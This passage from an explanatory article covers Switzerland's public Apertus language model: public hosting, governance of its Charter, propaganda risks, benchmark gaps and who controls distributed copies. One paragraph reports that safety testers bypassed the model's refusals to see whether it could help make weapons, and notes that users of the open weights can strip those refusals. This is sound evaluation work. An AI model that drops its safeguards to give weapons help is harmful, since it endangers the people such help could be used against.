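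Skeptics can say that commercial hosts already offer open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can withdraw their services or change a license, as Meta can with Llama. This concern is weaker for Apertus, because its license lets any host offer it. Commercial hosts and deployers also decide alone which version people get and what instructions it follows, and public hosting could do more about this problem. A public host could publish its system prompt, announce changes in advance and give users a way to appeal.

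Tan and colleagues also want public services to collect usage data that is now scattered among many companies, because developers need it to improve models. That would help Apertus, but it would give institutions close to the state access to people's questions. Running a private copy of the model would still be safer for the dissidents whom the Human Rights Foundation advises.

The Public AI Inference Utility, where Tan leads product development, is still far from what the proposal describes. Governments and companies, including Amazon, have donated its computing power, and the utility says it may later introduce advertising or paid subscriptions. A Swiss cooperative now works with the Apertus team on longer-term hosting. If the cooperative gave its users votes, they would have a more direct say in the service than taxpayers now have in the model.

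### Could a government use its own model for propaganda?

A public model could suppress criticism or repeat the government's views. China shows how effectively a state can make even private developers build models that do this. Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, has warned in Swissinfo that AI could help stabilize dictatorships built on mass surveillance. The risk exists in democracies too, because an elected government could cut the funding of a model that embarrassed it.

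The Apertus team's independence provides some protection, but it is also why voters have so little influence. Democracies deal with a similar tension in public broadcasting. A legislature can define a broadcaster's duties and let the public complain to an independent body, while forbidding ministers to edit the news. The Charter could have the same kind of legal basis, with the public approving its principles and politicians having no role in individual answers.

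A model can also have a political slant even if no minister intervenes. Article 7 of the Charter favors consensus, decentralized solutions and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Many Swiss people would agree with this, but someone campaigning to abolish the army might not consider it neutral. Critics can at least read the clause, test its effect and train a copy without it. Open weights are therefore a valuable check on a state-funded model, although its developers cannot learn from them which principles the public wants.

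### Could a public model be good enough?

Apertus is well behind the leading models. Sanders and Schneier report that it scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with more than 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus in its products, estimated that at launch it was about two years behind the best American models.

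Part of the gap probably comes from respecting website owners' wishes. But Ai2's fully open OLMo 2 did better than Apertus on the same test with less than half as many parameters, so openness alone cannot explain the gap.

Whether the gap matters depends on the task. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's national languages. The Zurich agency Liip tested it in ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions about the city, and found that even version 1.5 did not follow its sources closely enough. Liip has not used it in any client's project. One answer about Zurich's population was wrong partly because the search software had retrieved an outdated document. A housing office would need to fix that kind of problem whichever model it chose.

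Public institutions can also host or adapt someone else's model. AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch but later built mostly on models from Google and Alibaba. The later models were more capable, but AI Singapore could no longer find out exactly what data they had been trained on.

### What happens to copies

If Swiss voters won the right to rewrite the Charter, their changes would apply to the team's next release but not to existing copies. The team planned for this loss of control in its safety tests. Because users can remove the model's refusals of dangerous requests, testers bypassed them and checked whether Apertus could give useful help with making weapons. They judged that it added little to what people could quickly find elsewhere.

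Te Hiku can change its service and stop offering the old version, because it has not distributed copies of the weights. Its control would be much weaker if someone leaked them.

For a public agency that runs Apertus, however, the developer's lack of control can be an advantage. Ticino can correct its translation system without asking ETH Zurich or a foreign company. According to Swissinfo, the canton's migration office benefits most from the system. Many of the people whose papers the office handles are foreigners who cannot vote in Swiss federal elections. If the system mistranslated a Ukrainian woman's letter and the office then rejected her application, she could not vote to change the model or the office. She would need to know that a machine had translated the letter, and she would need the right to a human translation and an appeal. Her lawyer could test the public version of Apertus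 on the same letter, but only the canton could show which version and instructions it had used.
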